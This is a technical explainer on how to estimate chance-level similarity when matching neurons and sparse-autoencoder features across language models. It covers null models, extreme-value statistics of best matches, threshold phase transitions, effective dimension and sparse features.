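# Chance-level similarity when matching neurons and features across neural networks

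## What is compared across networks, and what "by chance" means

Two neural networks that start from different random values and train on the same data end up with different weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts, ask whether the parts still correspond. For example, if one network has a component that responds to Canadian place names, does the other have one too? The idea that such counterparts generally exist is called universality. Chris Olah and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as the last of three claims in *Zoom In*: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

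Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) argue in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* that if different models largely share the same parts, a careful analysis of one should carry over to others. If every model has its own parts, spending months of manual labour on the details of one makes less sense. They also point out that "universal" can mean several things. Two networks may produce the same outputs, reach them by the same steps, hold the same information somewhere in their layers, or contain individual components that do the same job. Matching components one by one concerns the last of these. Two networks could hold the same information but divide it among their components quite differently.

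Researchers usually compare two networks by finding, for each component of one, the most similar component in the other, then reporting the fraction of components that have a close match. But the best match among thousands of candidates will be at least a little similar even if the networks have nothing in common. How similar depends on what "nothing in common" means, and there are several reasonable definitions.

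### Neurons and dictionary features

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. Part of each layer is a block of neurons. When the vector $x$ for some token arrives, neuron $j$ turns it into a single number, its activation:

$$a_j(x) = \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

Here $w_j$ and $b_j$ are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Running $N$ tokens of text through the model gives a list of $N$ activations for each neuron. A model the size of GPT2-medium produces 98,304 of these lists, one per neuron.

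Single neurons are hard to compare across networks because many of them respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A second network could respond to all four but combine them differently in its neurons. The first neuron would then have no counterpart, even though the second network responds to the same kinds of input.

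Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the common way around this. An SAE is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the version that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, use, it has two steps:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ towards the original $x$ and penalises activity, so that most of the $f_i$ are zero on any given token. Each index $i$ is one dictionary feature. Like a neuron, it has an activation $f_i(x)$ on each token. It also has a decoder direction $d_i$, the vector that the SAE adds to the reconstruction when the feature is active. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted features of this kind from a one-layer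 language model and found many of them interpretable. The dictionaries are big. Wang and colleagues fit 24,576 features to 768-dimensional activations, separately at each layer.

A *unit* is one neuron or one dictionary feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an SAE's features gives weights that look very different but compute the same function. The same is true of the neurons in a layer. Unit 17 in one network therefore need not correspond to unit 17 in another. Researchers have to search for each unit's counterpart, and that search can turn up similar units by chance.

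### Correlation of activations, cosine of directions

The first way to compare two units looks only at when they are active. Feed the same $N$ tokens to both networks, write $a_t$ and $b_t$ for the activations of the two units on token $t$, and compute the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{(a_t-\mu_a)(b_t-\mu_b)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_b}$$

$\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each unit's activations. A correlation of 1 means that the two units' activations have an exact increasing linear relationship, −1 means an exact decreasing one, and 0 means no linear relationship. Doubling all of a unit's activations, or adding a constant to them, does not change the correlation.

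Correlation can be computed between networks that differ in size and architecture, as long as both process the same text. The networks can also use different tokenizers. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) aligns such models by keeping only the token boundaries that both share and averaging the activations between those boundaries.

For dictionary features there is a second option, which ignores the text and compares decoder directions. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

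$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d\rVert\,\lVert d'\rVert}$$

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) scales every decoder vector to length one beforehand, which reduces the formula to the product $d \cdot d'$.

Cosine similarity requires both directions to be in the same activation space, and two different models do not share one. If their activation vectors differ in length, the cosine cannot be computed. For example, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares the small language models Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, whose vectors have 512 and 768 numbers respectively. If the lengths match, the cosine can be computed but means little, because each model develops its own axes during training, and the fortieth coordinate in one has nothing to do with the fortieth in the other.

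*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applies an SAE fitted to one small transformer to the activations of other copies trained from different random seeds, and checks whether each feature is still active in the same places. The correlations were 0.96 to 1.00 on the SAE's own model, but only 0.03 to 0.51 on the other copies. After a rotation that aligned the two activation spaces, they rose to between 0.27 and 0.74. In Pythia-70m, at most about 8% of features kept a correlation above 0.5 without the rotation, compared with 15% to 51% with it.

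Researchers mostly use decoder cosines to compare two SAEs fitted to the same model's activations, the case Paulo and Belrose study. To compare different models, they correlate activations, as Wang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues do.

### Best-match similarity and match rate

Whichever measure one picks, comparing every unit of network A with every unit of network B gives a table of similarities $s_{ij}$. The *best-match similarity* of unit $i$ is the largest number in its row:

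$$m_i = \max_j s_{ij}$$

Here is a table with invented correlations for three units of A against five units of B.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 | B5 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.05 | −0.12 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| A2 | −0.18 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.14 |
| A3 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.17 |

The fifteen correlations average exactly zero, but the three best matches average 0.17. No unit here has even an approximate counterpart, so the whole increase comes from keeping only the largest of each unit's five correlations. The increase would be larger with more columns.

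The result also depends on the direction of the search. From B's side, each unit has only three candidates, and the best matches (0.08, 0.14, 0.21, 0.02 and 0.09) average 0.11. Wang and colleagues note that their measure, the maximum pairwise Pearson correlation, is likewise a different quantity from the Transformer to the other model than in the reverse direction, and they report both. In the search from A's side, A1 and A3 both match best with B3, which some matching rules allow and others forbid.

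The *match rate* is the share of units whose match passes a stated threshold under a stated matching rule. With a threshold of 0.15, two of A's three units have a match but only one of B's five does, although both counts use the same fifteen numbers. Match rates in real networks also vary a good deal with the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) counted neurons whose best correlation beat a baseline by a set margin. At their last checkpoint, the share was 11.33% for a margin of 0.4, 5.71% for 0.5 and 2.41% for 0.6. Paulo and Belrose call a feature shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both match the same counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7, and 42% of the features in their main pair of SAEs met that definition. Dravid and colleagues use no threshold and count the pairs of neurons that are each other's best match. A percentage means little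 without its rule and threshold, and readers also need to know what unrelated networks would have scored.

### Four ways for two networks to be unrelated

To get that figure one has to say what "unrelated" means. A *null* is a stated way in which the two networks could be unrelated, definite enough that one can generate similarities from it. The *chance level* is the best-match similarity, or the match rate, that one should expect under that null. Four nulls turn up in work on matching:

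- The responses to inputs are unrelated. Each unit keeps its own habits, how often it is active and how strongly, but whatever sets off a unit in one network has no connection with what sets off a unit in the other. Dravid and colleagues produce this situation by shuffling the token positions of one model before they correlate.
- The directions are random. Each decoder direction in one dictionary points anywhere in the space, without regard to the other dictionary. In 768 dimensions the cosine of two such directions is typically about 0.036 in size.
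- The layers share a space but not individual neurons. Both layers carry the same information, and the way each divides it among its neurons is arbitrary. Gurnee and colleagues approximate this by swapping a layer's neurons for random mixtures of them.
- The networks share architecture and data but have learned nothing. Dravid and colleagues run their whole matching procedure on untrained networks to see what it finds there.

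These can give very different answers for the same observation. Suppose a neuron in A has a best match of 0.4 among the 3,000 neurons of a layer in B, measured on 10,000 tokens that we can treat as independent.

If the responses are unrelated, a single correlation typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The largest of 3,000 such correlations is then roughly 0.036, at least for units whose activity is approximately normally distributed. The observed 0.4 is eleven times that, too large to be explained by chance.

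Suppose instead that the layers share a space but not individual neurons. For example, let B's layer have six neurons, uncorrelated with one another, and let the activity of A's neuron be a weighted sum of theirs. The squares of its six correlations must then add up to 1. At least one of the correlations is therefore $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$ or more in size, however B's neurons divide up the space, and even if none of them has the same function as A's neuron.

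Larger layers have a lower guaranteed best-match correlation, but they also offer more candidates, and real layers often use far fewer dimensions than they have neurons. Suppose the shared information spreads evenly over 75 dimensions and B's 3,000 neurons point in random directions among them. Each correlation is then the cosine of the angle between two random directions in 75 dimensions, typically about 0.12 in size, and the best of the 3,000 is about 0.40, the same as the observed value. So 0.4 is very good evidence that B's layer responds to related things, but in this example it is no evidence that B contains A's neuron. Showing that individual components are universal requires the second conclusion, and a shuffled-input baseline tests only the first.

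Any null for best-match similarity has to include the search for the best match. Lan and colleagues use random pairings of features as their baseline, which is reasonable for testing whether the geometry of two dictionaries agrees once the features are paired. For best-match similarity, that baseline would be too low. In the small table above, random pairs would give an average similarity of zero, while choosing the best matches gave 0.17 from the same numbers.

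### Finite data and shared structure

More data lowers the chance level in only one half of the 0.4 example. Under unrelated responses, the chance level is above zero because the number of tokens is limited. Going from 10,000 independent tokens to a million reduces it from 0.036 to 0.0036, and with enough text it approaches zero. Under a shared space, the chance level would stay at 0.40 because it depends on the number of dimensions and the number of candidates. The correlations in that example are exact, so there is no sampling noise for more data to reduce.

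More text also doesn't reduce the chance similarity between random decoder directions, because that depends on the width of the space. The same can be true of neurons in untrained networks. For example, if a text consists of 100 equally common tokens and each neuron responds to each token with its own arbitrary value, two neurons from different untrained networks will typically have a correlation of around 0.1 in absolute value. A longer text doesn't reduce this correlation, because it only repeats the same 100 pairs of values.

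Using more tokens reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't remove the similarity between a neuron and random mixtures of another model's neurons. Gurnee and colleagues computed their correlations over 100 million tokens. If those tokens were independent, sampling noise in a single correlation would be about 0.0001, far too small to matter even after a search through every neuron in the other model. They still subtracted each neuron's best match to random mixtures before calling it universal.

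## How large the best of many similarities gets when nothing is shared

The same exact calculation works for two of these nulls, unrelated responses and random directions. Suppose we take the activations of one unit from each network on $N$ tokens, subtract each unit's mean, and rescale each list to length one. The Pearson correlation of the two units is then the dot product of the two lists, which is the cosine of the angle between them as vectors. Subtracting the mean removes one dimension, so the vectors lie in a space of $d = N-1$ dimensions. If the tokens are independent, the activations are normally distributed and the units are unrelated, the two vectors point in independent random directions. Their correlation therefore has exactly the same distribution as the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions.

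### From one similarity to the best of M

If we rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages $1/d$. A single chance cosine is therefore typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, and a single chance correlation about $1/\sqrt{N}$.

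Now let the unit choose among $M$ unrelated candidates. The expected number of candidates with a similarity above $t$ is $M$ times the probability that a single one exceeds $t$. A natural chance level is the $t$ at which this expected number equals one. In high dimensions a chance similarity is close to normally distributed, and the probability of exceeding $t$ falls off roughly as $e^{-dt^2/2}$. Setting $M e^{-dt^2/2} = 1$ gives

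$$t \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{d}}$$

with $N$ in place of $d$ for correlations. The number of candidates enters only through its logarithm, under a square root. Halving the number of samples raises the chance level as much as squaring the number of candidates.

This formula is popular because it is easy to remember, but it overstates the chance level at realistic sizes. The normal tail at $z$ standard deviations is close to $e^{-z^2/2}$ divided by $z\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the derivation above dropped the divisor. For 32,768 candidates, the formula puts the best match at 4.56 standard deviations, where the divisor is about 11. A better estimate is the point that a normal variable exceeds with probability $1/M$, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. With 32,768 candidates, that point is 4.01 standard deviations.

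The normal curve is itself an approximation. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, give the exact density of the cosine between two random directions, and integrating it gives

$$P(\cos > t) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((d-1)/2)}\int_t^1 (1-u^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,du$$

Geometrically, this is the share of the sphere's surface that lies in a cap around the first vector. Any statistics package can compute it, because $\cos\cdot\sqrt{d-1}/\sqrt{1-\cos^2}$ follows Student's t distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom. The exact form matters most when there are few samples. As Cai and Jiang (2011) point out in *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices*, a correlation over four samples is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so a bell curve is a poor approximation.

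Here are the three versions for two sizes of activation space and three amounts of data. The first two rows use a dictionary of 32,768 features as the candidates, and the rest use the 98,304 neurons of a model like GPT2-medium.

| Comparison | Candidates | Leading formula | Normal quantile | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, $d$ = 768 | 32,768 | 0.165 | 0.145 | 0.144 |
| Cosine, $d$ = 4,096 | 32,768 | 0.071 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
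| Correlation, $N$ = 100 million | 98,304 | 0.00048 | 0.00043 | 0.00043 |
| Correlation, $N$ = 1,000 | 98,304 | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.134 |
| Correlation, $N$ = 100 | 98,304 | 0.482 | 0.428 | 0.412 |

The leading formula is 12% to 17% too high in every row. The normal quantile is accurate enough with about a thousand samples or more. With ten samples, the exact chance level would be 0.95, so a researcher could find a near-perfect match for almost any neuron by chance.

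$N$ in this table is the number of independent samples. Neighbouring tokens in a text are not independent, so a run over 100 million tokens may contain far fewer independent samples. The table includes the last two rows because the chance level depends heavily on that smaller number.

On average, one candidate exceeds the exact level in the table. The probability that none does is about $1/e$, so about 63% of unrelated units have a best match above that level. The average best match is slightly higher than the tabulated level, at 0.148 in the first row. Best matches vary little around this average, and 90% of random directions in 768 dimensions have a best cosine between 0.135 and 0.167. Counting strong negative similarities as matches too effectively doubles the number of candidates, but this raises the first row's level only from 0.144 to 0.150.

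### The largest entry in the whole table

The chance level is higher for the best-matched pair across two whole sets than for one unit's best match. Two dictionaries of 32,768 features have more than a billion cosines between them, and at 768 dimensions, one of those cosines should exceed 0.214 by chance. For two sets of 98,304 neurons compared over 1,000 samples, the corresponding correlation is 0.20. In the leading formula, $M^2$ replaces $M$, which increases the result by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to $2\sqrt{\ln M/d}$.

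The first level applies to a match rate because each unit is tested separately. The second applies when a researcher searches two networks and displays the most similar pair.

The largest of the billion cosines behaves as if they were all independent draws, even though only 65,536 vectors generate them. This is because, as Cai and Jiang prove, any two of the correlations are independent under this null, even if they share a unit. Heiny, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications*, also let entries depend on each other. In their table of normal variables, any two entries that share an index have correlation $r$, which cannot exceed 1/2, and all other pairs are uncorrelated. Earlier proofs covered $r$ up to 1/3. Heiny and colleagues show that the maximum still behaves like that of independent variables until $r$ gets very close to 1/2.

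The distribution of the maximum, and not only its typical size, is known in the limit. For $M$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, let $L$ be the largest cosine between any two of them. Cai and colleagues show that if $\ln M/\sqrt{d}$ approaches a constant $\alpha$ as both $M$ and $d$ grow, then

$$P\left(d L^2 - 4\ln M + \ln\ln M \le y\right) \to \exp\left(-\frac{1}{4\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(y+8\alpha^2)/2}\right)$$

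This is a Gumbel distribution, the usual limit for the largest of many variables whose tails fall off quickly. It requires the directions to be independent and uniformly distributed over the sphere. The standard form, without the shift $8\alpha^2$, also requires $\ln M$ to be small compared with $\sqrt{d}$. With 32,768 directions in 768 dimensions, $\alpha$ is 0.375 and the shift is 1.1, compared with a leading term of 41.6, so omitting the shift causes little error.

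With more directions for the same dimension, the largest cosine no longer shrinks towards zero. It approaches $\sqrt{1-e^{-4\beta}}$ if $\ln M/d$ approaches a positive constant $\beta$, and 1 if $\ln M/d$ grows without bound. These cases correspond to very short samples. For example, Cai and colleagues find that a similarity as high as 0.615 can occur purely by chance among 50 vectors in 30 dimensions.

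For a single unit and its $M$ candidates, there is a similar law. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) state it in *Are Discoveries Spurious?* for the largest absolute correlation $R$:

$$P\left(N R^2 - 2\ln M + \ln\ln M \le y\right) \to \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi}}\,e^{-y/2}\right)$$

They need activations whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, independent samples, uncorrelated candidates and a sample size large relative to $\ln M$. Shao and Zhou (2014), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Asymptotic Distributions of Coherence*, work out how light the tails have to be. For moderately heavy tails, the predicted maximum needs an upward correction proportional to the squared skewness of the data. With still heavier tails, even the rule that the table's maximum is near $2\sqrt{\ln M/N}$ can fail. Activations of a feature that is zero on almost every token are a severe case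 of such heavy tails.

Shao and Zhou also note that convergence to a Gumbel distribution is slow, and that computing the expected number of exceedances from the normal tail is more accurate, which is the same idea as the quantile method above. The gain depends on the sample size. For 32,768 candidates in 768 dimensions, the Gumbel law and the exact calculation both give a median best absolute cosine of 0.153. For 98,304 candidates and 100 samples, the Gumbel law gives 0.45 and the exact calculation gives 0.43.

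### The threshold at which false matches take over

The chance level of a match rate depends on how many units pass the threshold by chance. Hero and Rajaratnam (2011) derive this number in *Large Scale Correlation Screening*, with gene-expression data in mind. In their cross-correlation screening, a variable measured under one treatment counts as a discovery if its correlation with at least one variable under another treatment exceeds a threshold $\rho$ in absolute value. If the treatments are networks and the variables are units, the fraction of variables that count as discoveries is the match rate when several units may share the same counterpart.

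Let $P_0(\rho)$ be the probability that one chance correlation exceeds $\rho$ in absolute value, which is twice the cap probability above. A given unit fails to find any match among $M_B$ independent candidates with probability $(1-P_0)^{M_B}$. With $M_A$ units looking for a match, the expected number of false discoveries is

$$E = M_A\left[1 - (1-P_0(\rho))^{M_B}\right]$$

Hero and Rajaratnam give this expression for a search within one data set, and the same argument applies to two unrelated data sets. When $P_0$ is tiny, $E$ is close to $M_A M_B P_0$. Here are the values for two sets of 98,304 unrelated neurons and 1,000 independent samples.

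| Threshold on absolute correlation | Expected false matches | Share of units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.002% |
| 0.17 | 610 | 0.6% |
| 0.15 | 16,700 | 17% |
| 0.14 | 57,000 | 58% |
| 0.13 | 95,800 | 97% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.20 to 0.17 adds about six hundred false matches. Lowering it by a further 0.04 turns nearly every neuron into a match. Hero and Rajaratnam call this a phase transition and define the critical threshold as the point where the share of false discoveries starts to rise by more than one percentage point for each 0.01 taken off the threshold. For two sets of $M$ unrelated variables they obtain

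$$\rho_c = \sqrt{1 - (a_N M)^{-2/(N-4)}}, \qquad a_N = \frac{2\,\Gamma((N-1)/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma((N-2)/2)}$$

In the example, $\rho_c$ is 0.171. A match rate at a threshold of 0.25 would be almost free of this kind of error, while one at 0.14 would be worthless, even though the thresholds differ by only 0.11.

The critical threshold gets close to 1 when there are few samples. For 500 variables, Hero and Rajaratnam list thresholds of 0.188 with 550 samples, 0.413 with 100, 0.559 with 50 and 0.961 with 10. (Their printed formula gives slightly lower numbers, such as 0.398 for 100 samples, but matches the table if $a_N$ is doubled. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion.) Because the transition is abrupt, a researcher who overestimates the number of independent samples could choose a threshold that looks safe but is below the critical point.

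### When the candidates resemble each other

All of this assumes that the candidates are independent, but the neurons in a real layer are not. Many respond to overlapping inputs, and if one happens to correlate with an unrelated unit, its near-copies will too. Such neurons therefore offer fewer separate chances of a lucky match than the same number of independent candidates would.

In *Large-Scale Correlation Screening under Dependence for Brain Functional Connectivity Network Inference*, Lbath, Petersen and Achard (2023) simulated two unrelated brain regions with 500 signals each, measured at 150 time points, and varied how strongly the signals within a region correlated. When these correlations were stronger, fewer variables exceeded any given threshold by chance. They also prove that the formula for independent candidates gives an upper bound on the expected share of discoveries, provided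 that the signals are normally distributed, all cross-correlations have the same distribution and there are enough samples. Treating similar candidates as independent therefore tends to overestimate the chance level.

Treating the candidates as independent usually gives a chance level that isn't far off, because the chance level depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose that the 98,304 neurons came in 1,000 groups of near-identical copies. This would reduce the effective number of candidates almost a hundredfold, but with 1,000 samples the chance level would fall by only about a quarter, from 0.134 to 0.098. Fan and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 candidates, comparing independent candidates with a set in which half had a correlation of 0.8 with each other. They report that the distribution of the largest chance correlation changed only modestly.

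They also propose a method that needs no assumption about how the candidates correlate. It essentially replaces the unit with a list of random normal numbers, correlates that list with the real activations of every candidate, and records the largest value. Repeating this many times gives the distribution of what they call the maximum spurious correlation. Because the candidates' activations are real, the distribution reflects how they actually correlate with each other. The method still treats the samples as independent.

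Fan and colleagues mainly study searches in which the analyst may combine several candidates. They describe data on 90 people and 47,292 gene-expression measurements, where a regression on 25 selected measurements reproduced the activity of one gene with a correlation of 0.92. That figure should be compared with the best correlation that any 25 measurements could achieve with an unrelated variable. Even the best single measurement would reach about 0.43 by chance. The same kind of comparison is needed for a claim that a few neurons of one network jointly reproduce a neuron of another. For 98,304 independent neurons and 1,000 samples, the best single neuron has a chance correlation of about 0.14 in absolute value, while the best combination of ten would reach roughly 0.4 by Fan and colleagues' approximation. The second number is only a guide, because the approximation is a limit for large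 samples.

### Uneven use of the space

For decoder directions, the more doubtful assumption is that all directions in the space are equally likely. In a 768-dimensional space, almost every feature may have a sizeable component along the same few directions, and hardly any may have one along hundreds of others. Two unrelated features would then tend to be more similar than two random directions.

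To measure this, take the covariance matrix of the directions in a dictionary and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ be its eigenvalues, the variances along its principal axes. The effective dimension, which statisticians also call the participation ratio, is

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is $k$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes it as a softer version of a matrix's rank, because $d_{\text{eff}}$ falls gradually from $k$ towards $k-1$ as one of the $k$ eigenvalues shrinks, while the rank stays at $k$ until that eigenvalue reaches zero.

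The effective dimension is defined this way because it determines the typical size of chance cosines. If $x$ and $y$ are independent random vectors with mean zero and these variances, the average of $(x\cdot y)^2$ is $\sum_i\lambda_i^2$, and the average squared length of each vector is $\sum_i\lambda_i$. The average squared cosine is therefore approximately $\sum_i\lambda_i^2/(\sum_i\lambda_i)^2$, or $1/d_{\text{eff}}$. This lets a researcher estimate $d_{\text{eff}}$ without eigenvalues, by averaging the squared cosines of randomly paired features from the two dictionaries and taking the reciprocal. *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, models unevenly spread directions in the same way and substitutes $d_{\text{eff}}$ for the full dimension in the typical size of a cosine.

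How low would the dimension have to fall before chance alone produced cosines of 0.7, the cutoff that Paulo and Belrose use? In a full 768 dimensions, the probability that one random cosine exceeds 0.7 is about $10^{-114}$, so even a billion pairs make no difference. With 32,768 candidates spread evenly over fewer dimensions, the share of unrelated units with a match above 0.7 is

- 0.02% in 50 dimensions,
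- 0.6% in 40,
- 17% in 30,
- 68% in 25.

In about 25 dimensions, the best match among 32,768 unrelated directions typically has a cosine of 0.7. The approximations are too inaccurate to use in this range. For $d = 25$, the leading formula gives 0.91 and the normal quantile gives 0.80.

A single dominant axis can reduce the effective dimension of a 768-axis space to about 25. If one axis carries 20% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 24.5. Putting 24.5 into the formula for the best match would be a mistake, however, because the effective dimension reproduces the average squared cosine, while the best match depends on the extreme values, which now differ between units. A typical unit has only a small component along the dominant axis, and its best match among 32,768 would be around 0.3. A unit whose component is two standard deviations above average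 would find a match of about 0.64. Both are well above the 0.144 expected from 768 equally used dimensions and below the 0.7 expected from 25. A low effective dimension therefore indicates that chance cosines are larger than the width of the space suggests, but estimating the best match requires drawing random directions with the real covariance and running the search.

### A direction that all units share

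Covariance describes how directions spread around their mean. The mean itself can also raise similarity, and for cosines it does so for every pair at once. Suppose that each decoder direction in both dictionaries has a component $c$ along the same fixed axis and is otherwise random. The cosine of any two is then

$$\cos(d, d') = c^2 + (1-c^2)\cos(w, w')$$

where $w$ and $w'$ are the random parts. With $c = 0.5$, even randomly paired features have an average cosine of 0.25. The best of 32,768 in 768 dimensions is about 0.36 instead of 0.144, and $c$ would have to be about 0.8 before the best chance match reached 0.7.

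An effective dimension computed from the covariance misses a shared mean, because covariance ignores the mean. Leaving the mean in does not help much either. In the example, it would lower $d_{\text{eff}}$ to about 16, and the predicted best match for 16 equally used dimensions would be 0.82, more than twice the correct value. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which measures how varied language models' outputs are, computes the participation ratio on embeddings with the mean removed and notes that the mean direction otherwise dominates the result. For matching, it seems best to report the average cosine of random pairs, which reveals a shared mean, separately from the spread around that average.

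There is good evidence that language models' activations are not spread evenly across directions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that the average cosine between a model's representations of its inputs is far higher than evenly spread random vectors of the same width would produce. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that a small number of "rogue" dimensions account for most of the cosine between two token representations. Both papers measured a model's activations rather than an SAE's decoder directions. An SAE fitted to such activations may not show the effect as strongly, particularly if it handles the mean with a separate bias term. The average cosine between random pairs of features shows how strong the effect is for a given pair of dictionaries, and it takes very little compute to measure.

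Adding a constant to a unit's activity doesn't change its Pearson correlations, but a fluctuation shared across units does. If all units in both networks become more active on the first tokens of a document, for example, every pair has some positive correlation, and using more text only makes the estimate of it more precise. Heiny and colleagues recount a result by Fan and Jiang for variables that all have the same true correlation with one another. Once that correlation is large compared with $1/\sqrt{\ln M}$, the largest measured value is approximately normal instead of following the Gumbel law, because noise shared by all pairs now affects it more than taking the maximum over many pairs does.

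### When the search over candidates matters

The number of candidates matters most when the standard deviation of a single chance similarity is close to a quarter of the threshold. With 98,304 candidates, the best match is 4.26 standard deviations from the mean, so keeping it below 0.05 takes about 7,300 independent samples, and keeping it below 0.01 takes about 180,000. A study that has a few hundred effective samples, or that counts correlations of 0.1 or 0.2 as matches, has to account explicitly for picking the best of many candidates.

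Too little data can also hide real matches. If a neuron has a true counterpart with a correlation of 0.1, their measured correlation over 1,000 samples will be around 0.1, give or take 0.03. The best of the 98,304 unrelated neurons reaches about 0.14, so the search would usually return the wrong neuron. *Asymptotic Distributions of Largest Pearson Correlation Coefficients under Dependent Structures* (Jiang and Pham, 2023) proves a related result for variables arranged in a sequence, where each has a true correlation $r$ with its neighbour and weaker ones with those further away. The $M$ neighbouring pairs have the highest true correlation, but the other pairs, roughly $M^2/2$ of them, have more chances to produce a large measured correlation. The largest comes from a neighbouring pair once $r$ exceeds $(2-\sqrt{2})\sqrt{\ln M/N}$, which is 0.063 for 98,304 variables and 1,000 samples. Even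 a weak true correlation can therefore exceed the correlations that arise by chance, if enough pairs have it.

Searching any plausible number of candidates for the best match will not produce a high similarity by chance if the comparison is made over 100 million independent tokens, or between decoder directions that use most of a 768-dimensional space. In that space, even with $10^{50}$ candidates, the expected number of chance matches with a cosine near 0.7 is far below one. If unrelated units score highly in such a comparison, the cause must be something the networks have in common, such as a few heavily used axes, a shared mean, or activity that rises and falls together.

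## Chance matches among rarely active features

If a dictionary feature fires (has an activation above zero) on ten tokens out of a million and is zero on the rest, its correlation with any other feature depends almost entirely on those ten tokens and the few where the other feature fires. The formula for the best of many correlations assumed roughly normal activations, for which every token carries some information. With a rare feature, however, a million tokens can be about as informative as a sample of ten.

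Rarely active features are common. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a large set of SAEs for the language model Llama-3.1-8B, considers it satisfactory if about 10% of features do not fire once in 100,000 tokens. Features in wider dictionaries fire less often on average, because each token still activates only 50 features. The average feature fires on 0.15% of tokens in a dictionary of 32,768 features and on 0.04% in a dictionary of 131,072.

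### Counting coincidences

Take two features that are only ever on or off. The first fires on $k$ of $n$ tokens and the second, in another network, on $k'$. If they are unrelated, each firing of the second has a probability of $k/n$ of landing on a token where the first fires too. The expected number of co-firings is therefore $kk'/n$. When $k$ and $k'$ are small compared with $n$, co-firings are rare and nearly independent of each other, so their number $c$ approximately follows a Poisson distribution:

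$$P(c) \approx e^{-\lambda}\,\frac{\lambda^c}{c!}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{kk'}{n}$$

For activations of 0 and 1, the Pearson correlation reduces to

$$r = \frac{c - kk'/n}{\sqrt{k(1-k/n)\;k'(1-k'/n)}} \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{kk'}}$$

The number of tokens has almost dropped out of the correlation. What remains are the firings and how many of them coincide.

Now suppose $n$ is 1,000,000, every feature fires ten times, and we search 32,768 candidates for a match to one unit. Each candidate has a probability of about 0.0001 of co-firing with the unit by chance, so on average about 3.3 candidates co-fire with it once. One co-firing gives a correlation of about $1/\sqrt{10\cdot 10} = 0.1$. About 96% of units have at least one such candidate, so the best chance correlation is usually about 0.1, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 0.004.

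The Gaussian formula fails for rarely active features even though it gets the standard deviation of chance correlations right. If the correlation is 0.1 for one pair in 10,000 and practically zero for the rest, its standard deviation is 0.001, the same as the $1/\sqrt{n}$ for normal data with $n = 10^6$. But all of that spread comes from the few large correlations, which are the ones a search for the best match selects.

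The table repeats the calculation for other firing counts, again with a million tokens and 32,768 candidates that fire as often as the unit.

| Firings of each feature | Mean chance co-firings per pair | Co-firings with the best candidate | Best chance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0 for 97% of units, 1 for 3% | 1 for those 3% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | usually 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | usually 2 | 0.02 |
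| 1,000 | 1 | 7 or 8 | 0.006 to 0.007 |
| 10,000 | 100 | about 142 | 0.0042 |

The Gaussian formula is accurate only in the last row, where even unrelated features co-fire a hundred times.

In the first row, two units correlate perfectly if they happen to fire on the same token. Only 3% of units have such a match, but a dictionary of 32,768 features that each fire once would have about a thousand false matches that no threshold can remove. With 100,000 tokens instead of a million, 28% of the units would have a perfect match by chance.

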